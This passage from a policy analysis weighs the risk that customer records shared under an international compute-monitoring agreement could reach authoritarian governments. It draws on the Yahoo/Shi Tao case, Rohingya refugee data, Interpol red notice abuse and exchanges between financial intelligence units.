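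Two days later the Beijing State Security Bureau served an order on Yahoo's Beijing office. *The Disclosure of Email Subscriber's Personal Data by Email Service Provider* (2007), from Hong Kong's Office of the Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data, describes what happened, mostly from Yahoo's own account. Yahoo's lawyers in China had answered an earlier emailed demand by insisting on a formal order. When the order came, they checked that it was valid under Chinese criminal procedure and approved the release of the account's registration details, its log-in records and the contents of some emails.

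Shi had registered under another name, so the record did not identify him directly. According to CECC's *Changsha Intermediate People's Court's Written Judgment* (2005), a translation by a US government commission on China, Yahoo's data tied the network address in use at 11:32 p.m. to the newspaper's telephone line and street address. Witnesses testified that Shi had taken notes at the meeting and worked the night shift. After his detention, his wife gave the authorities his notebook, and he confessed. The court sentenced him to ten years in prison. By the time of sentencing, the state had plenty of other evidence, but it had presumably learned from Yahoo's record which newsroom to search.

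Michael Callahan, Yahoo's general counsel, told the US Congress in 2006 that the company had known nothing about the nature of the investigation. The Dui Hua Foundation, which works on behalf of prisoners in China, later examined a copy of the order that it believed to be authentic. Its *Police Document Sheds Additional Light on Shi Tao Case* (2007) reports that the order named the suspected crime as "illegally providing state secrets to foreign entities". The foundation pointed out that Chinese courts have often used this charge against dissidents. Lantos (2007), who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, announced the committee's conclusion that Yahoo had given Congress false information and that Yahoo employees had known it was a state secrets case. Callahan apologized for not correcting his testimony, and at a congressional hearing Yahoo's chief executive, Jerry Yang, apologized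 to the families of the jailed dissidents.

For a compute scheme, the actions of Yahoo's Beijing lawyers matter more than what its head office knew. The lawyers followed the procedure: they demanded a proper order, verified it and released what it covered. An official who handles requests under an AI agreement could do the same and still help to jail a journalist, because a state can present a political prosecution as an ordinary criminal case. The lawyers also had reason to fear prison if they refused, and any compute provider with staff in an authoritarian state is exposed to the same pressure.

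Shi's attempts to get redress in Hong Kong went badly. Yahoo's Hong Kong company, which owned the Chinese site, would not show the privacy commissioner the order or the data it had released, because its lawyers in China had advised that these might be state secrets. The commissioner found this concern reasonable and ruled without seeing the order or the data.

Shi lost his appeal too. The Administrative Appeals Board held in *Administrative Appeal No. 16 of 2007* (2007) that Yahoo had not disclosed "personal data", since nobody had verified the sign-up details and the address belonged to a business. The board contrasted this with internet access companies, which hold verified names and identity card numbers. A KYC record would be closer to what those companies hold, so the customer would have a stronger legal claim, but the police could also identify them much more easily. The board added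 that Shi had in any case consented to the disclosure by accepting Yahoo China's terms of service, which allowed it "in accordance with legal procedure". By that reasoning, almost every cloud customer has already consented to similar disclosures.

The case is only partly comparable to sharing compute customer data. An email account uses far too little computing to reach a threshold set in FLOP. Shi also lived in China and Yahoo kept his data there, so China needed no other government's help. If he had used a provider in Toronto, the Bureau would have had to steal the record or ask Canada for it, and a sharing agreement would have given the Bureau a channel for that request.

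### Rohingya refugees' data

Bangladesh's government passed refugees' records to the government of Myanmar. More than 800,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, have fled Myanmar for Bangladesh since 2016. In 2018 the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, and Bangladesh began to register them jointly and issued them with a "Smart Card", which they needed for food, health care and other aid. Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021) found that Bangladesh then gave Myanmar at least 830,000 names, with thumbprints and other data, so that Myanmar could decide whom to let back in. Myanmar accepted about 42,000.

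UNHCR and Human Rights Watch agree that the data was transferred but disagree about consent. UNHCR told Human Rights Watch that it had not helped draw up the lists, but that those sent from 2019 onward used data from the joint registration. In its June 2021 reply, UNHCR said staff had asked every family separately whether Bangladesh could share the family's data with Myanmar, had confirmed the answer at least twice, and had given the same aid to those who refused.

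Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees, and 23 said nobody had explained this when they registered. One found the box for sharing ticked "yes" on his receipt, which was in English, a language only three of the 24 could read. The one man who remembered being asked said he had not dared to refuse because he needed the card. Twenty-four interviews are too few to show how many of the 830,000 refugees misunderstood, and UNHCR conceded only that a fuller explanation might have helped in some cases.

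Twenty-one of the refugees learned that Myanmar had cleared them for return, and all of them went into hiding in other camps. One had also appeared on a Myanmar list of suspected militants and feared the clearance was a trap. By June 2021 Bangladesh had not forced anyone in the camps to go back, and UNHCR said it had found no harm from the sharing. But the refugees had reason to be afraid, because Bangladesh had forced Rohingya to return in the 1970s and 1990s.

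Under its guidelines, UNHCR should not give individual case information to a refugee's country of origin. But data on refugees from Myanmar reached that country after UNHCR gave it to Bangladesh, which had a repatriation agreement with Myanmar. When Human Rights Watch asked to see the data-sharing agreement, UNHCR replied that it needed Bangladesh's permission to release it.

### Activists at the UN Human Rights Council

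The accusation that the UN's human rights office in Geneva gave activists' names to China is only partly proven. It comes from Emma Reilly, a lawyer who worked there until the UN dismissed her in 2021. Her written evidence to the British Parliament, *Instrumentalisation of the United Nations by the People's Republic of China*, says that a senior official secretly told China in advance which activists planned to attend sessions of the Human Rights Council. Reilly reported this in 2013 and says that the practice dated back to 2006, that the office refused to do the same for Turkey, and that the Council's rules require states to make such requests publicly. She also told NDTV that some delegates had reported police visits to their families, and arrests.

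The office admits part of this. Radio Free Asia's *Former UN Official Calls For Probe of Rights Body* quotes an email in which an official acknowledged that the office had "occasionally confirmed" names to states "in limited circumstances". The official said the office had stopped in 2015, had taken care not to endanger anyone and knew of no resulting harm. Reilly maintains that the practice continued. Both accounts agree that the office confirmed some names to governments before 2015. Special treatment for China, any later disclosures and the harm to families remain allegations.

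A 2017 press release, which the campaign group UN Watch quotes in *A history of Tistounet's dirty tricks campaign*, describes Chinese and other officials regularly asking, days or weeks before a session, whether particular delegates would attend. China already had the names, so the office did not need to send a list, only to confirm attendance. If it did so in time, China could put pressure on a delegate's relatives before the delegate spoke.

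Other governments also had trouble finding out who had received which names. Reilly quotes a 2019 statement in which the official in charge says he told people who asked that the office had no access to the names, although it did. If Reilly quotes him accurately, member states that wanted to protect their own residents could not rely on what the organization told them.

### Iran and the atomic energy agency

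The closest comparison for technical secrets is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. In June 2025 Iranian media reported that documents Iran's intelligence service took from Israel showed that the agency had given Israel the names of Iranian nuclear scientists, and that Israel had then killed some of them. The agency rejects the charge, and nobody seems to have independently confirmed it. Israel had other ways to learn such names. Its agents stole part of Iran's nuclear archive in 2018, and a public 2007 UN sanctions list named two scientists who later died in attacks.

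A few weeks earlier, the agency had itself accused Iran of collecting and analyzing highly confidential agency documents, and said it had conclusive evidence. If that is right, a state under inspection obtained its inspectors' files, and a compute registry would face the same threat from its own members.

The IAEA's confidentiality rules are strict on paper. Its statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information learned on duty. The standard inspection agreement, which Iran has signed, bars the agency from passing what it learns to any state, but lets it give specific information to its Board of Governors and to staff who need it. The exception for the Board is a weak point because the Board has 35 member states, and journalists often obtain its restricted reports on Iran within hours. Even so, these rules protect secrets far better than the Machine Intelligence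 Research Institute's draft treaty, which provides for unfiltered transfers to Washington and Beijing.

Iran's accusation had consequences even though it was unproven. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that June, Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the agency, and some lawmakers accused its inspectors of spying. Members could likewise leave an AI agreement if they suspected that their firms' records were reaching a rival.

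### What compute reporting would have in common with these cases

Consent would do little to protect compute customers. Anyone who needed AI chips would have to register, as the refugees did to get their cards, and would click through terms of service, as Shi did. Customers would at first have more choice than the refugees, because they could rent from a provider in a country outside the agreement, but advocates of common rules want to remove that option.

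A treaty could limit use of the records to finding large training runs, but once a record reaches a ministry in an authoritarian state, that state's security service needs only a domestic order to read it. Yahoo's users had not provided their details for use by prosecutors, as the Hong Kong board accepted, yet a domestic order overrode their expectations within about a day.

Onward transfer looks harder to prevent. A democracy might share records only with governments it considers safe, but one of those governments might have its own agreement with the state that the customer fled. Bangladesh had such an agreement with Myanmar. Thailand returned the Uyghurs to avoid retaliation from China, according to the Thai deputy foreign minister. A government under that kind of pressure could hand over a customer file with far less public attention than deporting 40 men would attract.

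The customer would probably not find out about a disclosure, and so couldn't contest it, warn relatives or move. Most of the refugees Human Rights Watch interviewed learned they were on a list only after Myanmar had approved them, and Reilly says the activists neither knew nor agreed. AI regulators would have a legitimate reason not to tell customers, because a warning could help a developer hide a forbidden training run. That reason applies only to a handful of suspects, but a confidentiality rule written for them would probably cover every name in the system.

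## What does Interpol's experience show?

Interpol, the international police organization, has 196 member countries and is the largest system through which democracies and authoritarian states exchange names. Its constitution commits it to human rights and bars it from political activity. A review team checks alerts, and a commission hears complaints from the people named in them. Interpol has used these safeguards in their current form for about ten years, and a compute agreement would probably promise similar ones.

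Interpol has no power to arrest anyone. Each member runs a National Central Bureau, usually inside its own police force, and these bureaus send each other requests through systems that the General Secretariat operates from Lyon, France. A red notice asks police in all member countries to find a person and provisionally arrest them while the requesting country seeks extradition. A diffusion can request the same, but the national bureau sends it directly to countries of its choice.

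### How Interpol checks an alert

Under Article 2 of Interpol's constitution, members cooperate "in the spirit of" the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Article 3 strictly forbids Interpol from engaging in any activity of a political, military, religious or racial character. The ban on political activity grew out of a dispute over misuse, according to Just Security's *Why Interpol's Member Nations Should Reject Its New Privileges and Immunities Agreement*. In 1950 Interpol's predecessor published a red notice on Czechoslovak dissidents who had hijacked planes to reach West Germany. In response, FBI director J. Edgar Hoover pulled the United States out of the organization, which adopted the ban in 1956.

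Neither article defines its terms, and their meaning has shifted. As Kanetake points out in *INTERPOL's Red Notices* (2026), Interpol regarded terrorism as political and therefore off limits until the mid-1980s, but it has since committed itself broadly to fighting terrorism. There were good reasons for the change, but it also means that a government can bring a political opponent within Interpol's remit by labelling them a terrorist.

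Under Interpol's *Compliance and review*, member countries are primarily responsible for ensuring that their own requests follow the rules. In *Corrective Measures and the Problem of Transparency at INTERPOL*, Magri, Bromund and Grossman criticize the organization for presuming good faith even from governments that repeatedly break the rules. If police in state A want to catch a critic who now lives in state B, state A's Interpol bureau submits the critic's identity, a description of the alleged crime and details of the arrest warrant.

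The Notices and Diffusions Task Force then screens the request. Interpol set up this team of lawyers, police officers and other specialists in 2016. Software flags some risks, and the team also looks for warning signs such as a recent change of power in A, or news that another country has recognized the person as a refugee. If the team has doubts, it can ask A for more evidence, or ask a country that refused to extradite the person why it refused. If the team rejects the request under Article 2 or 3, A may not pursue the matter through Interpol, but it can still contact B's police by other routes.

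The team can act only on what it knows. A won't mention in its request that the alleged embezzler used to run an opposition newspaper, and B's asylum office may have good reasons for keeping the person's refugee status confidential. The check's value also depends heavily on whether it comes before or after other countries receive the alert.

| Channel | When other countries receive it | Who checks it |
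|---|---|---|
| Red notice | After approval | The task force, before publication |
| Diffusion seeking an arrest | At once, by email, with a warning that review is pending | The task force, afterwards |
| Other notices, such as blue notices, which ask for information about a person | At once, in the shared databases, with a similar warning | The task force, which can hide the entry if it has doubts |
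| Direct message between national bureaus | At once | Normally nobody except the police forces involved |

When the task force rejects a diffusion that has already gone out, the Secretariat tells the recipients and asks them to correct their national databases. It can't correct those databases itself or free anyone who has been detained. *Interpol meets in Hong Kong as regimes weaponize its powerful 'notices'* (Tatlow, 2026) describes the case of Idris Hasan, a Uyghur who says China was punishing him for human rights work. Moroccan police detained him at Casablanca airport in July 2021 on a Chinese red notice. Interpol cancelled the notice the following month, but Morocco held him for 43 months.

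### How a person can challenge one

Anyone who thinks Interpol holds data on them can submit a request to the Commission for the Control of Interpol's Files. The commission charges nothing and doesn't require a lawyer. It can order the Secretariat to delete an alert, but it does not award compensation. Since March 2026 it has accepted requests only through an online portal, according to *CCF launches new online portal* (Reynolds, 2026).

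The commission has four months to answer a request for access to data and nine months to decide on deletion, counted from the day it declares the request admissible. It often misses both deadlines, according to *Safeguarding INTERPOL's Systems* (2026) by the European Criminal Bar Association, a body of defense lawyers. One reason is its workload, which grew from 975 admissible requests in 2017 to 2,586 in 2024, according to Red Notice Law Journal (2026). Another is that the commission must ask the Secretariat what is on file. Bromund, Magri and Grossman's *INTERPOL Adopts Changes to CCF Statute* (2026) reports that the Secretariat sometimes took six months to answer in 2024.

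In November 2025 Interpol's General Assembly, where all members vote, gave the Secretariat 45 days to say whether it holds data on the person. But the Assembly also decided that the commission must wait if the Secretariat is doing its own review of the data, and set no deadline for that review. ECBA believes the commission can still order Interpol to block an alert temporarily while it waits, but Bromund and colleagues fear that a strict reading would prevent this, leaving someone who is detained and close to extradition with no quick remedy.

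The commission's procedure also favors the state. After someone complains, the commission questions the country that issued the alert, but it doesn't show the person the country's replies until it announces its decision, even if the country is willing to disclose them. The person therefore can't correct a false statement before the decision and has to apply for a revision afterwards.

An Interpol alert can restrict a person's travel for a long time even if it is eventually removed. Igor Pestrikov, a major shareholder in a Russian magnesium producer that the state wanted to nationalize, fled to France after the authorities accused him in June 2022 of abetting the misappropriation of funds. Russia then sent out a diffusion, a type of Interpol alert. *How Moscow tracks down its opponents thanks to Interpol*, by the French investigative outlet Disclose, reports that Pestrikov waited seven months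 for an answer to his complaint. In April 2024 he learned that Interpol had removed the alert because it found Russia's information "formulaic" and the case mostly political. By then he had been unable to leave France for nearly two years.

This case would appear in Interpol's statistics as one in which the safeguards worked, and in a sense they did. But Pestrikov could complain only because he knew about the alert, and many people don't learn of an alert against them until a border guard stops them.

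### What the leaked figures can support

In January 2026 Disclose and the BBC published an investigation based on thousands of internal Interpol documents from a whistleblower. Disclose's *Revelations on the misuse of Interpol by the world's most repressive regimes* puts the number of red notices in circulation at 86,000, with less than 10 percent of them public. Interpol's press office supplied that figure. More than 77,000 notices are therefore missing from Interpol's website, and the people named in them can't find out about them there.

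The leak also revealed which countries had issued the most red notices as of September 2024, figures that Interpol refuses to publish. JURIST's *Leaked Interpol files reveal states abuse red notices to target dissidents* (2026) lists Russia first with 4,817, followed by Peru with 4,457 and Tajikistan with 3,493. Russia also had 5,240 diffusions seeking arrests. A high count is not evidence of abuse by itself, since Peru holds competitive elections and countries differ in how readily they use the system. But Tajikistan has about a fourteenth of Russia's population, so it had roughly ten times as many notices per head. Some Tajiks did join Islamic State, but Disclose found that the government also uses false terrorism claims to track down dissidents.

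The task force identified 2,462 non-compliant red notices and diffusions in 2024. Most of them probably weren't attempts at persecution, since only about one in eight failed on human rights or neutrality grounds. Kanetake gives Interpol's own breakdown, in which 111 broke Article 2 (human rights), 194 broke Article 3 (neutrality) and 2,157 failed for other reasons. These include missing criteria and a lack of cooperation from the requesting country, according to the law firm Nyman Gibson Miralis.

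The failure rate depends on how many requests the task force examined. Interpol issued 15,548 red notices in 2024, according to Red Notice Monitor. If all 2,462 failures had been new requests for red notices, the rate would have been 2,462 ÷ (15,548 + 2,462), or about 14 percent. The true rate must be lower, because the 2,462 also include diffusions and older notices that the task force cancelled on review. For the 305 failures under Articles 2 and 3, the same calculation gives at most 1.7 percent.

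This fits Interpol's usual defense that only about 2 percent of wanted-person alerts break those two articles. Red Notice Monitor objects that the figure leaves out alerts refused on other grounds. More seriously, it counts only the violations the task force catches. If a reviewer believes a false fraud charge, the alert counts as compliant. And when a political request also has defective paperwork, the reviewer can easily refuse it on that ground without calling a member state's motives political, so some of the 2,157 may be political cases.

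The commission's figures have the opposite bias, because they start from people who object. At least 322 people got their files removed in 2024 after complaining. Red Notice Monitor reports that the commission processed 2,411 cases that year, but the two numbers don't give a success rate, because many people ask only what data Interpol holds, and others write as a precaution when Interpol has nothing on file.

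Close to half of the 194 Russian files that the commission reviewed in 2024 failed Interpol's standards. Russia had about 10,000 red notices and arrest diffusions in circulation, so the commission reviewed about 2 percent of them and found about 1 percent improper. If all the others were sound, Russia's abuse would be a small part of its use of Interpol, but if they failed at the same rate, nearly 5,000 alerts would be improper. The true number is presumably somewhere in between, since people with strong cases are the most likely to complain, but it can't be determined from these figures.

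Money also affects who complains. The commission's procedure is free, but few people would know what to argue without a lawyer. Exiled Russian businessmen can usually afford a specialist, unlike most Tajik laborers in Moscow. Ranking countries by complaints will therefore tend to understate abuse by countries that persecute poor people.

Freedom House counted 126 incidents of transnational repression in 2025 and linked 11 of them to red notices or diffusions, according to Peters & Peters' *INTERPOL abuse identified in latest Freedom House report* (2026), though the count misses unpublished diffusions. Interpol is therefore one of several tools that governments use to pursue their critics, and they can turn to another when it fails.

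### How abuse moves to channels with fewer checks

Border police arrested Veronika Tsepkalo, an opponent of Belarus's ruler Alexander Lukashenko, and seized her car as she drove from Albania to Greece on August 29, 2024. Belarus had reported the car to Interpol as stolen. Interpol was already supervising Belarus closely because Belarus had misused its systems before, but it monitored the database of stolen vehicles less than it monitored red notices. According to Disclose, Interpol removed 83 vehicles linked to Belarus from the database nearly two months after the tactic was discovered.

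The commission has authority over such entries. Interpol's *Table of decision excerpts* includes 2024 rulings on a stolen-vehicle record and a travel-document record. But a stolen-car report contains no political claims, and a reviewer who sees only a registration number has no reason to look up the driver.

Direct messages are a much larger gap. National bureaus exchanged more than 28 million of them a year as of 2021. EJIL: Talk!'s *The Channel INTERPOL Has Chosen Not to Watch* (2026) counts 27,525 notices and 30,015 diffusions in 2025, which works out to nearly 500 messages for every notice or diffusion. Most messages are presumably routine police business, but a bureau can also use one to ask another country to locate or arrest someone.

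Leaked emails show that in February 2023 Russia's Interpol bureau wrote to the Armenian and German police about Armen Aramyan, a founder of the student magazine Doxa, who had left Russia while under sentence. It asked them to check their "demographic, immigration and criminal registers" and send anything useful. It did not mention that Aramyan was a journalist. The German police would not comment, so it is not known whether they replied. Aramyan told the BBC that he didn't expect Germany to hand over his address, but that even small pieces of information seemed valuable to the Russian authorities.

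Turkey did reply to similar requests. According to Disclose, its bureau gave Russia detailed information about Lyubov Sobol, an ally of the late opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and Gleb Karakulov, a defector from President Putin's security service. At the time of the exchange about Karakulov, Russia was under special measures that were supposed to cover its messages as well as its notices.

Since then Interpol has reduced its own oversight of messages. Under a rule the General Assembly adopted in November 2024, the Secretariat may read a message only if a bureau copied it in or gave permission, or if it learns of a possible violation. A year later the Assembly applied much the same restriction to the complaints commission. Police forces have an ordinary reason to want privacy, since messages can concern secret investigations. But EJIL: Talk! points out that after a dissident persuades Interpol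 to delete a red notice, the same government can send a message the next day asking another country to make the arrest on the same facts. Neither the Secretariat nor the commission will normally see the message, and the dissident will probably never learn of it.

Interpol has also added a new formal channel, the silver notice, which lets a country ask others for information on assets connected with a person's alleged crimes (Interpol, 2026). On December 1, 2026, the General Assembly voted unanimously to make it permanent after a pilot of almost two years. Ben Keith, a British lawyer whom Tatlow interviewed, agrees that following the money is a sensible way to fight fraud and corruption. But he warns that silver notices have fewer checks than red ones, are harder to remove, and can lead banks to freeze or close an exile's accounts.

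### What Interpol does about states that break the rules

The Secretariat can withdraw an individual officer's access, supervise a national bureau more closely, or suspend the bureau's right to use the system. A suspension of more than three months needs approval from the Executive Committee, a small group of police officials whom the members elect. Interpol calls these steps "corrective measures" and insists they aren't punishments. Its constitution has no provision for expelling a member.

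Interpol's corrective measures can work. Magri and colleagues describe a bureau whose notices had a non-compliance rate of 30 to 40 percent over six months, with many aimed at activists and critics. After Interpol applied corrective measures, the rate reportedly fell to zero within two years. This is good evidence that supervision changes which notices a bureau submits. It is weaker evidence of a change in how the government treats its critics, because the bureau might have started sending messages instead of notices. Outsiders can't check whether it did, because Interpol has not named the country.

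Russia's case is better known because Interpol announced it. From March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, headquarters had to approve every Russian notice and diffusion. In early 2024 this review blocked 14 requests, half of them against judges and the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, which had issued a warrant for Putin's arrest. Despite these measures, Interpol staff were still recording "flagrant violations" in January 2025, including messages about people who had criticized the war.

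Interpol anyway relaxed the measures it had introduced after the invasion. Disclose reports that it lifted them, while JURIST, citing the BBC, says Interpol dropped some of them in 2025. Charlie Magri, a lawyer who used to work at Interpol, told Tatlow that even specialists aren't sure what remains in force. A leaked memo from April 2025 still listed Russia among six countries under close monitoring, along with Belarus and Syria. Turkey had never faced corrective measures, although the Secretariat had noted in January 2025 that Turkey's share of non-compliant files was higher than most countries'.

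An Interpol spokesperson told Tatlow that confidentiality encourages the country concerned to cooperate, keeps politics out of the process, and protects police work on other crimes. This argument has some merit, because a government that is publicly embarrassed may stop answering questions about drug traffickers. But a police officer in state B who is deciding whether to act on A's request would surely want to know that Interpol has A under supervision. Magri and colleagues want a public register of the countries under measures, and argue that asylum authorities and courts need it too.

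Amnesty International's *Misuse of Interpol Red Notices to Target Dissidents a Grave Institutional Failure* (2026) goes further, calling for Interpol to be willing to suspend abusive member countries. But Interpol is useful partly because nearly every country belongs to it. Disclose, which also criticizes Interpol, credits it with helping to catch Radovan Karadzic and Ratko Mladic, both convicted over the Srebrenica genocide, and Rocco Morabito, a leader of the Calabrian mafia. Interpol cites the case of Sean McGovern, once among Ireland's most wanted men, who was awaiting sentencing for directing an organized crime group. Interpol (2026) also reports 21 arrests from a joint hunt for fugitives by investigators from 57 countries. Suspending a large country would protect its exiles from pursuit through Interpol, but it would also make it easier for some murderers to hide there.

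### Legal immunity as an obstacle to reform

People harmed by an improper alert can rarely sue Interpol. The organization has had broad immunity in the United States since 1983, when President Reagan granted it after Leon Steinberg, a Florida man, sued over a notice that confused him with a wanted criminal. Oussama El Omari, a US citizen whom the United Arab Emirates had convicted in his absence, sued because Interpol would not delete a red notice on him. A federal court dismissed the case in 2021, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal the next year.

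Interpol was more exposed to lawsuits in Europe, which may have helped exiles a lot. In 2015 it paid a net €1.5 million to settle a case that Indonesian nationals had brought over a red notice. Within a year it had created the task force and given the complaints commission a new statute with binding powers. It had also changed its agreement with France, where it is headquartered, to block similar claims. Just Security argues that fear of further lawsuits encouraged the reforms. The timing supports this, though the article acknowledges other pressures, including European data protection law and a bestselling book by William Browder, an investor whom Russia had pursued through Interpol.

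In November 2025, Interpol's General Assembly adopted an agreement that would give the organization near-complete immunity for processing data in every country that joins the agreement. Just Security urges governments not to sign, arguing that the threat of lawsuits is one of the few outside pressures on Interpol. Kanetake concludes that the remedies available through Interpol's commission fall far short of the minimum that human rights law requires for restrictions this serious. This would weaken any claim by Interpol that people don't need the courts because they can now go to the commission.

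### What defense lawyers want to change

The European Criminal Bar Association (ECBA) has the most detailed reform plan. Its members represent people who contest Interpol alerts, so they mostly see cases that have gone wrong, but their proposals are modest. The ECBA wants the commission to have more staff and to give regular updates to people waiting for a decision. Its main demand is that people who complain can see the state's answer and reply to it before the commission decides.

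States could still keep some material secret, but they would have to give reasons and provide a summary. If a state had no good reason for refusing a summary, the commission would give the material little weight. In the rare case where even a summary would do damage, the plan suggests that a senior commission official could read the secret material and argue against it on the person's behalf.

Another proposal concerns exiles who write to the commission before any alert exists, explaining why their government might misuse Interpol against them. In the past, Interpol often blocked a later alert in such cases until the commission had ruled. Now the commission forwards the warning to the Secretariat and does nothing more unless the person files a separate application. ECBA wants it made clear that the commission can still block an alert before publication. ECBA's argument is good because someone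 who has already written to Interpol won't be surprised by an alert, so a short delay does little harm to police work.

The same lawyers worry that exiles who warn the commission of danger may reveal their refugee status or address in doing so. The commission now has to pass on the information it receives. The General Assembly lets only authorized staff of the Secretariat see it, but Interpol hasn't said who they are or how many. People in the greatest danger may decide that asking for protection is too risky.

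None of this would address direct messages. In December 2026 the General Assembly did endorse revised quality standards for national bureaus, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *INTERPOL General Assembly wraps up in Hong Kong* (2026). It is too early to know whether they will make a difference.

### How far the comparison carries

States mostly use Interpol notices to circulate accusations. Under a compute agreement they would use requests or searches to obtain information, which would be harder for a victim to detect. Hasan knew about the red notice on the day the Moroccan police detained him. Aramyan learned that Russia had asked Germany about him only because someone leaked the emails and reporters came to see him. Without a similar leak, an engineer whose provider had disclosed a customer record would not find out.

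A complaints commission would therefore protect compute customers much less than it protects people with red notices, however fair its procedure. It would also give little warning of abuse. Interpol's critics could show that something was wrong with Russia's files partly because 194 people complained. A compute scheme that secretly exposed 194 exiles might receive no complaints, and its managers could truthfully report that they knew of no abuse.

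Mistakes in sharing customer data would also be harder to undo. Interpol can cancel a notice and ask 196 countries to delete it, which works some of the time, but nobody can make state A's police forget an address. Interpol already treats checking first as safer for arrests, since it holds back red notices until the task force has approved them. The case for checking first is stronger when states share information, yet what Interpol members send through the channels they use to gather information is reviewed late or not at all.

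Improper requests would be easier to spot under a compute agreement than at Interpol. Interpol deals with almost every kind of ordinary crime, so a fraud charge against a theater director looks routine. An agreement about very large training runs would have a far narrower purpose, and a request about an exile newspaper's $5 server would fall outside it whatever the charge. There would also be fewer requests. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP or more might leave a few hundred reportable customers worldwide, so officials could examine each request properly instead of screening thousands with software. This advantage would last only as long as the purpose stayed narrow, and Interpol's changing view of terrorism shows that members can widen a purpose without rewriting the rule.

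Interpol's failure rates can't predict how often states would misuse compute records. Both the 2 percent that Interpol cites and the rate of nearly half for Russian files reviewed after a complaint depend on how Interpol's checks work and who complains. The way governments respond to checks does carry over. Russia sent messages about people whose notices Interpol had refused, and Belarus reported a car. Neither tactic depended on whether the system sent accusations out or drew information in. If an AI agreement reviewed formal requests carefully but also gave regulators a private channel for "technical questions", a government that wanted an exile's address would ask for it through that channel.

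Disciplining members of an AI agreement would be at least as hard as disciplining members of Interpol. A new agreement could include a power to expel members, which Interpol lacks. But members would most want to keep the states with the most compute. China is one of these, and Freedom House holds it responsible for more transnational repression than any other country. Interpol's members have continued to work with Russia to catch ordinary criminals. Members of an AI agreement would have an even stronger reason to overlook what happened to a few exiles, because they would be trying to prevent the training of dangerous AI systems.

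## How well do limits on sharing financial intelligence work?

Bank customer records are the most similar to compute customer records of all the records that governments already exchange on a large scale. Nearly every country has an office that can ask its foreign counterparts what banks there know about someone. The rules of this exchange limit how the receiving country may use the answer. The offices have been working on these rules since they first met in 1995, and a compute agreement would probably borrow from the rules.

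### From a bank's report to a foreign government

The charter of the Egmont Group (2025), the international association of financial intelligence units (FIUs), defines an FIU as a national center that receives and analyzes reports of suspicious transactions and passes on the results.

A bank might send such a report when a customer with a modest salary receives a large transfer from abroad. The bank must not tell the customer, because a warning would help a real money launderer. The FIU compares the report with information it already has, asks banks for more if necessary, and sends anything that looks criminal to the police or prosecutors.

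Financial intelligence can reach many bodies within a country. Colombia's FIU, the UIAF, answered 382 requests to search its databases in the first half of 2026, according to its annual report, *Informe de gestión 2026* (2026). The national police made 196 of these requests, prosecutors made 151, and other bodies, including the Supreme Court and the migration service, made 35. Colombian law has also counted the unit as part of the country's intelligence community since 2013.

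About 180 FIUs take part in request-based sharing. If the FIU in state A is interested in someone who banks in state B, it sends a request to B's FIU over the Egmont Secure Web, the association's encrypted network. B's FIU searches its own files, asks banks and other agencies if it needs to, and replies. FIUs also send each other information without being asked.

### What the Egmont and FATF rules require

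Egmont Group members approved the group's current binding rules in July 2025. The *Principles for Information Exchange Between Financial Intelligence Units* (2025) state that FIUs should exchange information freely "on the basis of reciprocity and mutual assistance". B helps A because B will want A's help later, and an FIU may refuse a partner that seldom cooperates. If B turns down a doubtful request about an exile, it may therefore get no answer when it asks A about a drug gang's accounts.

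A's request must describe the case and its link to B, give a reason and, as far as possible, state how A will use the answer. It should be specific and no broader than necessary. If B enforces these rules, A can't ask for the accounts of all its citizens in B. But a request about one named person that cites a plausible charge would pass.

B's FIU should be able to send any information it could obtain for a case of its own. This can include police files, administrative records and commercially held data as well as bank statements, so an FIU that asks about a transfer may receive a home address.

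Purpose limitation is the main restriction on the receiving side. A may use the information only for the purpose for which A requested it or B supplied it, and needs B's consent to use it for anything else or to pass it on. A must also protect the information at least as well as it protects similar domestic information, which is a low standard if A protects its own citizens' data badly. Under a rule added in 2025, FIUs whose databases other agencies can search directly must store foreign information so that those agencies can see it only to the extent the sender has agreed.

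The consent rule is weaker than it looks. B should agree to onward use promptly and as fully as possible, and unless B explicitly refuses, A may assume that it consents to every recipient named in the request. If A's request lists A's state security service and a busy official in B answers the question but overlooks the list, A may assume that B has consented to the service receiving the answer.

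B may refuse to provide information if A can't protect it. B should not refuse on the grounds that the case also involves taxes, that its banks owe their customers secrecy, or that A's FIU is a police unit and B's is not. Political persecution is not among the listed grounds for refusal. The closest provisions allow B to withhold consent to onward use if that use would do clearly disproportionate harm to a person's legitimate interests or conflict with fundamental principles of B's law, but by then A's FIU already has the information. An official in B could also argue that a political case has nothing to do with money laundering and so falls outside the exchange, but only if the official knew that the case was political.

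The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering rules, presses countries to cooperate. Its Recommendation 40 calls for the widest possible range of cooperation, and the detailed notes contain much the same limits on purpose and confidentiality and the same list of improper reasons for refusing. FATF assessors examine each country, and those with serious failings can end up on its "grey list", which makes foreign banks wary of them. A poor mark on Recommendation 40 also automatically starts a compliance process at the Egmont Group, according to *The FATF's Long Shadow Over Civic Space* (Reimer, 2026). Assessors count weak confidentiality against a country, but they have no test for whether the country protects dissidents from foreign requests. A country that refuses too many requests, however, risks a bad mark.

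### How Belarus obtained Ales Bialiatski's bank details

Ales Bialiatski led Viasna, a human rights group in Minsk that helped victims of political repression. Belarus dissolved the group in 2003 and would not register it again. To keep it going, Bialiatski received foreign donations through bank accounts he opened in his own name in Lithuania and Poland.

At the trial, the court heard part of a 28-page note by Belarus's security service, the KGB, on Viasna's leaders. The note stated that Bialiatski and his deputy, Valiantsin Stefanovich, had accounts abroad to finance their support for victims of repression. According to OMCT's *Third day of the trial against Ales Bialiatski* (2011), a report for two human rights organizations, this note led to the requests to Lithuania and Poland.

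*Justice Ministry official resigns due to Belarus-related scandal* (Tracevskis, 2011) reports that on February 2, 2011, Belarus's justice ministry asked Lithuania's for data on both men's accounts. One bank, DnB Nord, supplied its data at once, and the Lithuanian ministry sent it to Minsk on March 28. Another bank, SEB, refused, so the ministry took it to court in Vilnius. The judge ordered SEB to comply, and its data was sent on June 6. Polish prosecutors sent Belarus their own data the same month.

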